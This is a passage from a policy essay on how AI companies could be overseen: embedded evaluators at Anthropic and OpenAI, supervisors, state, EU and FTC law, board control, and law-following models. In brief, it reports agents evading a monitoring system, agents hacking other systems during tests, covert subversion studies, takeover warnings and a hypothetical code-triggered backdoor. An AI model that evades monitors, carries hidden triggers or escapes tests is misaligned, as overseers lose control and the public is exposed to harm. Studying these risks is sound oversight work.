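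| Federal Trade Commission | In force | Documents and testimony it demands | Mostly after the event | Only through an order or a court | Binding orders, and fines for breaking them | Congress, while the president influences who sits on it |
| Three bills in Congress | Proposed | Test results and, under one bill, the company from inside | Before release, or earlier | Yes | A blocked model and, under one bill, liability for harm | Congress |
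| Supervisor designed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | Proposed | What an employee sees | During development | Yes, a short list of actions | A stop order | An independent body |

The European Commission is the only body already operating that can order a model off the market on its own, and it can do so only in Europe. The evaluators who have the most access have no authority to stop anything.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

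An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Someone who sees only the model also can't tell whether the company monitors all its uses, or how staff respond to alarms.

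Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Japanese journalist 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that the six METR staff got company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can make them remove some sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the first assessment lasted eleven weeks and involved about fifteen staff interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no compensation except free use of Anthropic's models.

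Without this access, the public couldn't have learned what Anthropic's published estimate of its AI speedup left out. In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

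METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement, but Anthropic did not have to act on it.

Redaction also did more harm in the autumn than in the spring. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR got access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. With a few exceptions that METR noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. By November, Anthropic was redacting most of the key evidence. Rivals want to know how a company speeds up its research, so redactions will probably be heaviest on recursive self-improvement, where the public has most reason to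 want the evidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. But Gyges wrote before METR published its autumn findings, and METR's readiness to contradict Anthropic is some evidence that it is independent. The objection about staffing is harder to dismiss, because two and a half people can examine only a small part of what thousands of agents do. Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

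### OpenAI's assessors and Apollo's complaint

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained using rewards. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment, and Apollo Research will investigate whether the models could covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

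Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also has to approve each member of the team. It pays for the computing power but not for the assessment. Transluce doesn't consider its access comparable to an employee's.

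The most restrictive term is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so its public report will have to leave out the models that outsiders know least about. If Transluce found that one of these models deceived its testers, OpenAI's board-level safety committee would receive the finding, but the public wouldn't. Transluce could still disclose that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions.

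Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six spent four months studying whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo had expected to do more. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

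In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). With so little access, Apollo could answer part of its question about training and almost nothing of its other three questions. OpenAI's Mark Chen said the complaint mischaracterised the initial access the company intended to give (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Nightingale, a nonprofit safety group, judged that the access offered was too little for Apollo's assignment and less than OpenAI had announced.

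The two sides are still negotiating, so Apollo may still get what it wants. But it has no way to compel agreement, and its only real leverage is to complain in public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such arrangements might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or their findings had little influence on decisions. The dispute also weakens OpenAI's case against government-led oversight. Faisal reports that the company believes the US government lacks the necessary expertise and offers assessors like Apollo as the alternative.

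Outside evaluators can be useful even when they have no authority over a company. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitored OpenAI's agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also discovered that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began, which was a serious gap. OpenAI has since reported that it monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, though it might have made this change without the tests.

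They also need employees who will talk to them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, tell its oversight bodies that the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak and weakened outside accountability. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. The three researchers give only one side of a disputed story, but if their former colleagues are now afraid to talk, an evaluator with office space and system access will learn less than the formal terms suggest.

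### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's books against existing rules.

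OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If OpenAI is right, a company can comply while choosing its own assessors, approving their staff and deciding what they see. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, although the White House can press it in other ways, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

The public also can't easily judge the government's own testing. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but chose not to publish it. Voters can't tell whether an official applied a standard properly if they don't know what it is, though there may be good security reasons to keep particular tests secret.

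### From evaluator to supervisor

When Amodei promised to embed evaluators, he cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that he left out three things that make bank supervision work. A supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for payment, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can freeze a product or block a dividend as a last resort. METR took no money from Anthropic, but it has no power to escalate to an order or to block anything.

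Rosenbacke and colleagues would start by asking every company that builds or uses frontier AI three questions:

1. Who inside the company has the power to refuse, and who is answerable when it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the company do once AI is producing new AI too quickly for people to review?

A real answer would include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. If a company had never tested a stop, the researchers would rather it admitted that than described a procedure.

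They propose one measure for each question. The first is to name a person for every consequential decision. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. Outsiders would see a summary, but the names of those who objected would stay confidential to protect junior staff. Each AI agent would also have a named owner and a stated purpose, and would stop on a set date unless somebody renewed it.

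Their second measure is a supervisor with authority to stop a company from starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. All the companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors' salaries. A supervisor would take a concern to a senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, who therefore couldn't dismiss them.

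The third measure is to publish how long each model takes to build and how long it takes to check. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about "review debt", meaning questions about one model that remain open when work on the next begins. If a company leaves three questions open about each model, it will start its fifth with twelve unanswered. They don't think checking has to be faster than building, but to limit this debt, each company would announce in advance which checks it must complete before the next step.

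A company could publish the names, the times and the rule now, without waiting for rivals. A supervisor's power to stop the work would need a contract. It would eventually need a law, because a company facing an expensive stop could leave the contract or move the work elsewhere. American banking developed in a similar order. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined its member banks and expelled those that failed, and legislation came later.

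A supervisor may fail to use the authority it has. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor can also become too close to the company, as when American regulators let Boeing check its own 737 MAX before two crashes that killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors to serve fixed terms, declare their interests and wait before they can work for the company. They accept that these rules would only reduce the danger, because the people able to do the job have often worked for an AI company or will later.

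### What existing law can do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The largest frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

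The law's main purpose is to gather evidence for later rules, and its penalties are small for a company like Anthropic. The maximum is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kaplan disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. If California counts operations the same way, the law may not cover some of the models it was written for.

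*Trust but Verify* also shows how regulators and companies draw on the same few experts. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, another (Dean Ball) OpenAI, and a third the emergency office that receives the incident reports. The report discloses these moves, and nothing suggests that anyone behaved improperly. But officials who expect to work for a company later may treat it leniently. The waiting period that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for supervisors would therefore make sense for regulators too.

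The European Union has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company earned revenue at Anthropic's August rate for a full year, 3% would be about $2 billion. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December over the agents that hacked other systems during internal tests, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report.

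Some lawyers think those tests are beyond its reach (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but the companies hadn't set out to test them there. The Commission's better argument is that the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to manage risks from developing them as well as from selling them. If the lawyers are right, though, European officials may have no power over a model during the months when it contributes most to building its successor.

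The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its much older power over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents from both companies on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Unlike METR or Apollo, the FTC can compel answers. It could also treat a company's broken safety promise as deception, which might give some legal force to pledges like those in the accord.

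The FTC can order a company to delete its models. In 2021, it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. But the agency usually acts after something has gone wrong. It is also not well insulated from the White House, since Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Anthropic has reason to be wary of a federal investigation because Judge Lin found that officials had punished the company for criticising them, although this one also covers OpenAI.

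### Proposals to let the government say no

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals in Congress, none of which was law on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how early and how firmly officials could intervene:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
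- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would do most to fix the weaknesses in the present arrangements, because a company couldn't dismiss a government evaluator. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but the bill would still need Trump's signature. Most of its measures would also take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in April 2027, they would begin in October 2028. Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew so quickly in 2026 that AI companies could be working very differently by then.

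Legislators could give a regulator standing authority to act and to adjust its thresholds, so that they don't have to keep up with every new model themselves. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends creating such authority before a crisis. The regulator could start by demanding information and testing, and go as far as restricting a company's access to computing power. Such broad powers are also dangerous, as Hegseth's use of a supply-chain law against Anthropic showed, so companies would need a quick way to appeal and the regulator would need to publish its reasons.

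Amodei's November plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would make what Anthropic now does voluntarily a legal duty for every frontier company. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. EconoTimes reported in December that Anthropic had set itself a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model for research, less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposes.

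David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so rules they helped to write may protect them from competition. But a waiting period hurts the leading company most, so it would be a poor way to protect Anthropic. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by applying the rules only to the most capable models and by keeping the companies from writing the tests. Paying evaluators from a common fund, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, would also help.

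Microsoft wants to require government testing of the models that define the frontier before they are released. It also wants limits on autonomous AI research that become stricter as autonomy and risk increase. These limits would address internal deployment more directly than testing before release. The rules would apply first to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models lead the rankings. Microsoft competes with these companies and also sells computing power. It wants regulators to build on standards already emerging in the industry and to involve industry experts from the start, though officials would keep the final say. Involving industry in this way would help a government short of expertise, but it could also lead to regulatory capture.

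Microsoft's proposed "externally controlled safety brake" on high-consequence systems could pause, isolate or shut down unauthorised activity. Whether it would give outsiders control depends largely on what "externally" means. If the brake were outside the AI system but controlled by the company, it would improve technical control, but the company would still decide when to use it. If an independent supervisor controlled it, the brake would come close to what Rosenbacke and colleagues want.

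### Companies in other countries

None of the American proposals would place officials inside Moonshot, a Chinese AI company. The EU can regulate foreign companies that sell there, and could restrict a Chinese model just as it could an American one. But a sales ban does little to control a model whose weights are already public. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that in that case there is no company where a supervisor could be placed.

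Waiting also risks losing ground to foreign competitors. Moonshot is only about three months behind the best closed models, so if American companies waited 90 days before using a new model for research and Moonshot didn't wait, a single delay could use up almost the whole lead. That is the worst case, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, and Moonshot may benefit from what American companies release. The November chip rule could also slow Moonshot down, which would let American companies wait longer. So a government that wants its own companies to develop AI more slowly has a reason to control chips abroad.

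An international agreement would work better than a permanent handicap. Microsoft wants governments to make their tests compatible, so that one country could accept another's results. The Basel Committee is a model for this. Authorities from 28 jurisdictions agree on common banking standards, and each supervises its own banks. Even rivals have accepted inspection. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. China would need its own reasons to join, and it has at least one, because an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco can break into computers in Shanghai as easily as computers in New York.

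## Changing who owns the companies and whom their AI serves

Laws and treaties take years to arrange, but a company's directors could dismiss the chief executive or cancel a training run within a week. The people who appoint those directors therefore have a power that embedded evaluators lack. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given some of this power to people who are supposed to put the public ahead of profit.

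### Who appoints Anthropic's board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh the public good as well as profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who delay a model for safety reasons therefore have some protection against investor lawsuits. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors who neglect to balance profit and the public good, but the rest of the public can't.

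Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that let it elect more directors over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It now elects four of the seven. The current trustees are a global health executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat is vacant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this group looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

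The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit (Zinner 2026, in *Anthropic After the IPO*). A trustee who did the job badly would answer to the other trustees, not to voters.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed who fills the other three seats. Previously, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and a group of investors elected one. Now a single share, held by a company that belongs to Anthropic's seven founders, elects all three. The share carries 50.1% of the general vote but has no claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, and that it expires after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Investors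 bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the offering that Anthropic (2026) completed on 20 November, but the founders can outvote them in any general vote on which the founders agree.

The trust also lacks full control of one of its four seats on the seven-member board. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its decision to dismiss that director without cause, and put the matter to a vote of employees. The trust therefore fills three seats freely, the founders fill three, and the employees may decide who holds the seventh. One founder, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic can put her there because Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from its usual requirement that the committee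 be independent.

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees know the models well, which is a good reason to give them a say. But *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that the listing made hundreds of them worth more than $100 million each, so they are not impartial.

The trust also has to fill its seats on the board. One of its directors resigned in May, and the board still had a vacancy in late October. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. With three of the trust's directors and three others on the board, he could have decided any tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

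### What the trust can block

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The charter that loops examined contained a narrower provision, which required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust's directors could object in time.

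Neither account establishes who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The law scholar Kevin Frazier said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. As far as is publicly known, the trust has never stopped a model's release.

Anthropic's board might one day have to stop the work that investors paid for. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. Kornbluh quotes a warning to investors that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing. Zinner puts the amount due in the twelve months after September at $70.7 billion. A director who voted to hold back a model would be voting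 for the company to earn less from computers it had already promised to pay for.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's structure includes a clearer power to stop a release and a link to elected officials. Since October 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all its directors. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general confirms these powers. The agreement also explicitly authorizes the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Californians elect their attorney general, so voters could punish one who let OpenAI break the agreement. No elected official has a similar role supervising Anthropic's trust.

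In ordinary cases, though, Altman or a person he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to notice a problem and intervene. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". At least two of the foundation's directors have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is an observer on the company's.

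Kornbluh reports that Christiano has warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover in the next six to twelve months. It counts in OpenAI's favour that a director can say so publicly. But one director can't halt a release alone, and there is no publicly known case of the committee halting one.

On 17 November 2023 an earlier OpenAI board used its main power and dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left. The episode shows that a board can have an undisputed right to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. Fortune says that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason for the dismissal, while an independent review that Stokel-Walker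 cites attributed it to a breakdown in trust instead. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether a board would stop a company for safety's sake.

Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, whose independent board clashed with its owner, Unilever, over sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension investments. A critic complained to Fortune that the board members could do whatever they wanted, however much it harmed Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. A board meant to stop dangerous AI needs this freedom to cost its owner money. To be democratic as well, it would have to answer to somebody other than the owner, as OpenAI's foundation does to some extent.

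### Shares without control

A government could buy part of an AI company to gain more influence over it, but at Anthropic this would achieve very little. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company, and neither has a vote on general matters. Even if a national wealth fund bought every ordinary share, it could not elect a director if the founders stayed united.

The fund would get a share of the profits, which might make the government a worse regulator, because ministers would have a financial reason to hope that regulators found nothing wrong. Suppose the fund owned 10% of Anthropic at the company's $1.5 trillion valuation, a stake worth $150 billion. If regulators then ordered a long pause and the share price halved, the treasury would lose $75 billion.

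A legislature could set up a public AI developer or buy a company outright. To control it, the legislature would need to write a charter that sets by law who appoints the directors, what they must publish and which uses of its AI need a vote. Unlike a forced takeover in an emergency, this would let legislators set the limits before the executive branch had the models. But if one government owned the developer, people everywhere else would still depend on that government's restraint.

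### A joint project of allied governments

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together with companies. The partners would agree on a pilot project, invest more if it went well, and gradually merge the remaining frontier projects into it. Eventually they would seek agreements with their adversaries. Training would take place at a few highly secure sites. Countries and companies would have a strong reason to cooperate, because access to advanced chips would depend on it.

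Belfield argues that such a project could be safer, less prone to misuse and more legitimate than one led by a technology company or a single state. It would gain legitimacy because several elected governments would share decisions that a few executives now make, and voters in each country could replace their own representatives. That gain would be incomplete, since people in countries outside the alliance would live with the results but have no vote.

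The drawback is that almost all the most capable AI would be in one place. If every frontier project joined the partnership, governments could no longer use one company's model to check another's, and whoever captured the partnership would have the exclusive access that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about.

Voting rules could reduce this danger. Suppose five governments run the project, and each has a 10% chance of coming under a leader who would misuse the AI. If one government is in charge, the chance of misuse is 10%. If three of the five must approve each use, and the risks are independent, the chance falls to about 0.9%. But democracies often get into trouble at the same time, so the true figure would be higher. And if all the data centres were in Texas, an American president could send in troops and ignore the vote. The partners would also have to spread the hardware across several countries,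 so that no member could run the largest models alone.

Belfield expects that institutions like this could take years or decades to build, as the international regime for nuclear energy did. The proposal also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computing power, which makes frontier projects expensive, visible and few. Belfield accepts that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for a joint project. This now looks like a serious problem, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the computing threshold that Belfield and California both use to define frontier AI. If other groups can get close to the frontier with modest resources, a joint project can't include all the important work.

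### Competition law

Competition authorities take the opposite approach and try to keep any one company from becoming indispensable. They can block mergers, forbid exclusive contracts and make firms let customers move their data to a rival. Marciniak argues that they should look beyond the companies that sell models and examine the whole network of chips, cloud contracts, software and access to users, because rival models may depend on the same supplier.

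An authority that counted Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as independent products would miss an important connection between them. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it through Gemini. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to finance some of Anthropic's rent and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. The suppliers' shares carry no general vote, but Zinner points out that their contracts set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay. There is no evidence that any of them has used these rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

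Competition law is also slow. The US government sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025. In Cotra's worst case, a company gets out of reach within months. It is also generally legal to win by making a much better product, so a company that pulled ahead through its own research might break no competition law. Rivals that agreed to slow down for safety, however, might have to explain why their agreement wasn't a cartel.

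Marciniak concludes that competition policy is necessary but not sufficient, and that it must be combined with public research capacity, a say for workers and enforceable ways to challenge decisions. For example, having several suppliers on the market doesn't help a person whose benefits agency has already picked one.

### Publishing the weights

Open-weight models spread power more thoroughly than competition law can, because the maker can't withdraw a copy that a ministry, university or small firm already has. A country could require companies to publish their models' weights, or it could fund a public model and publish those weights.

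Publishing models has two weaknesses as a remedy. A company that publishes one model can keep the next one to itself, so having copies of current models doesn't protect people against a more powerful one later. Publication also can't be undone. People with their own copy of a model can train away its refusal to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and no supervisor can stop them.

A legislature could limit the harm by letting companies publish a model only after independent tests and a delay. If software companies needed six months to fix the weaknesses a new model could find, its weights could stay private for that time while defenders used the model. But the public would always have a slightly older model, which would not be enough to defend a country against a company whose progress had suddenly become ten times faster.

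### Selling every model a company uses

Cotra would address that danger by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. In the earlier calculation, a rival that could work five times faster, for instance by buying the leader's best model, fell 7 points behind instead of 35. Outsiders would also learn much sooner what the leader's AI could do.

Legislators would have to close several loopholes in a duty to sell AI models. A company could charge a billion dollars, or sell enough computing time to run a thousand copies while running a million itself. It could also sell a version with so many safeguards that it was useless for research. The law would need rules on price and capacity, and a definition of when two versions count as the same model. It would also need an exception for testing, because otherwise the duty to sell a model would begin before anyone could check it.

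The more serious objection is that some models shouldn't be sold to everyone. Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted partners because a tool that finds weaknesses in software is also useful to criminals. Under Cotra's rule, a company with such a model would have to sell it or stop using it. That might be sensible, because a model too dangerous to sell may also be too dangerous to use in building its successor. But it would also deprive defenders of the tool. A narrower rule could require the company to sell only to vetted buyers, including rival developers and several governments. But if the company chose the buyers, it would keep much of the power the rule was meant to remove.

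Companies also have less time for safety when their rivals are closer, as Cotra acknowledges when discussing attempts to keep companies level. A company with a 90-day lead can spend 60 days checking a new model and still release it first. If a duty to sell cuts the lead to 20 days, the same checks put the company 40 days behind, and its managers will be tempted to shorten them. A legal minimum of 60 days for all companies would remove that temptation, at least among companies in the same country. Measures that bring competitors closer together therefore need a compulsory waiting period, like the one Amodei has proposed, more than measures that leave one company far ahead.

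Nate Sharpe, commenting on Cotra's essay, asks whether it would be better to stop AI from matching human researchers. If governments could do that, companies would have no runaway lead to share.

### AI that obeys the law instead of its owner

Cotra's other remedy would leave ownership unchanged but require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Such a model could refuse a criminal order, as an honest employee might, which would restore a protection that obedient AI removes.

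How much this achieves depends on the law. The table assumes that the owner is the person or agency giving the instruction.

| Instruction | A model that obeys its owner | A model that obeys the law |
|---|---|---|
| A chief executive orders it to destroy records that a court wants kept | Destroys them | Refuses |
| A president orders surveillance that a court has banned | Carries it out | Refuses |
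| An agency asks it to study lawfully bought records on millions of people | Does so | Does so |
| A ministry tells it to apply a new law that abolishes appeals | Applies it | Applies it |
| A government demands data that another country's law forbids it to hand over | Does what the owner wants | Breaks one law or the other |

The third case was part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and law-following AI would have given Hegseth most of what he asked for. This may be the right result if, as Cotra believes, companies shouldn't have the power to overrule governments. But it relies heavily on legislators, who would have to forbid a harmful use before anyone could stop a model from carrying it out.

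The law can also be unclear for months, as it was after Hegseth ordered contractors to boycott Anthropic. An AI model handling a contractor's purchasing would have had to decide whether to cancel the contractor's orders from Anthropic. A person in this position would ask a lawyer. Similarly, a sensible rule for AI would be to follow any court order in force, choose the action that is easier to undo, and refer the question to a named person.

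Conflicts between countries' laws have no such answer. A company could train its model to follow the law of the place where an action takes effect, but an agent that moves money from Frankfurt to Singapore through a server in Virginia acts in three places at once. Governments have treaties that cover some of these conflicts, but they would need more. Some laws also deserve to be disobeyed. In a dictatorship, the ruler writes the law, and AI that always followed it would help him enforce it without relying on soldiers who might hesitate.

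A narrow duty avoids some of these problems. Models could refuse to help with serious crimes, with keeping someone in office illegally and with defying a court, but wouldn't have to report minor offenses such as speeding. Companies could add stricter rules of their own. The narrow duty would still keep the most important protection against a coup, as long as the courts stayed independent.

### Who writes the rules, and who checks the model

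The company now writes its model's constitution, the document describing how the AI should behave and whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. This helps guard against an employee or executive who asks an existing model for help. It is a weaker safeguard against the company as a whole, because Anthropic can rewrite the document and train the next model on the new version. A legislature could set the few rules that protect elections and courts, and leave the model's conversational style to the company. The public could help make the remaining choices.

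A published constitution also doesn't prove that the company trained the model to follow it. Cotra wants companies to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train the model to follow something else, and wants a third party to verify those controls. A company could require two people from separate departments to approve every change to the training data, and keep a log that neither could alter. An outside auditor could compute a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights. Changing even one parameter would change the fingerprint, so the auditor could use it to check whether customers were using the model that had passed the tests.

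The fingerprint can't reveal a secret loyalty that the model already had when it was tested. Suppose an engineer trains a model to obey whoever types a certain ten-digit code. A tester who tried a million of the ten billion possible codes at random would have a one in 10,000 chance of finding the right one. The auditor would do better to examine how the company made the model, including the training data, the people who changed it and any AI that helped.

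That last check matters because a disloyal model could corrupt the next one. If auditors started with a company's fifth model and the fourth had prepared its training data, they would also have to find out who had controlled the fourth. Such records are much easier to start early, while people still do enough of the work to know what they are signing.

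## Giving the public a direct say

Proposals for trustees, auditors and law-abiding models all assume that companies will keep building more capable AI. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argue that the public should first decide whether it wants companies to do so.

### A vote before the building starts

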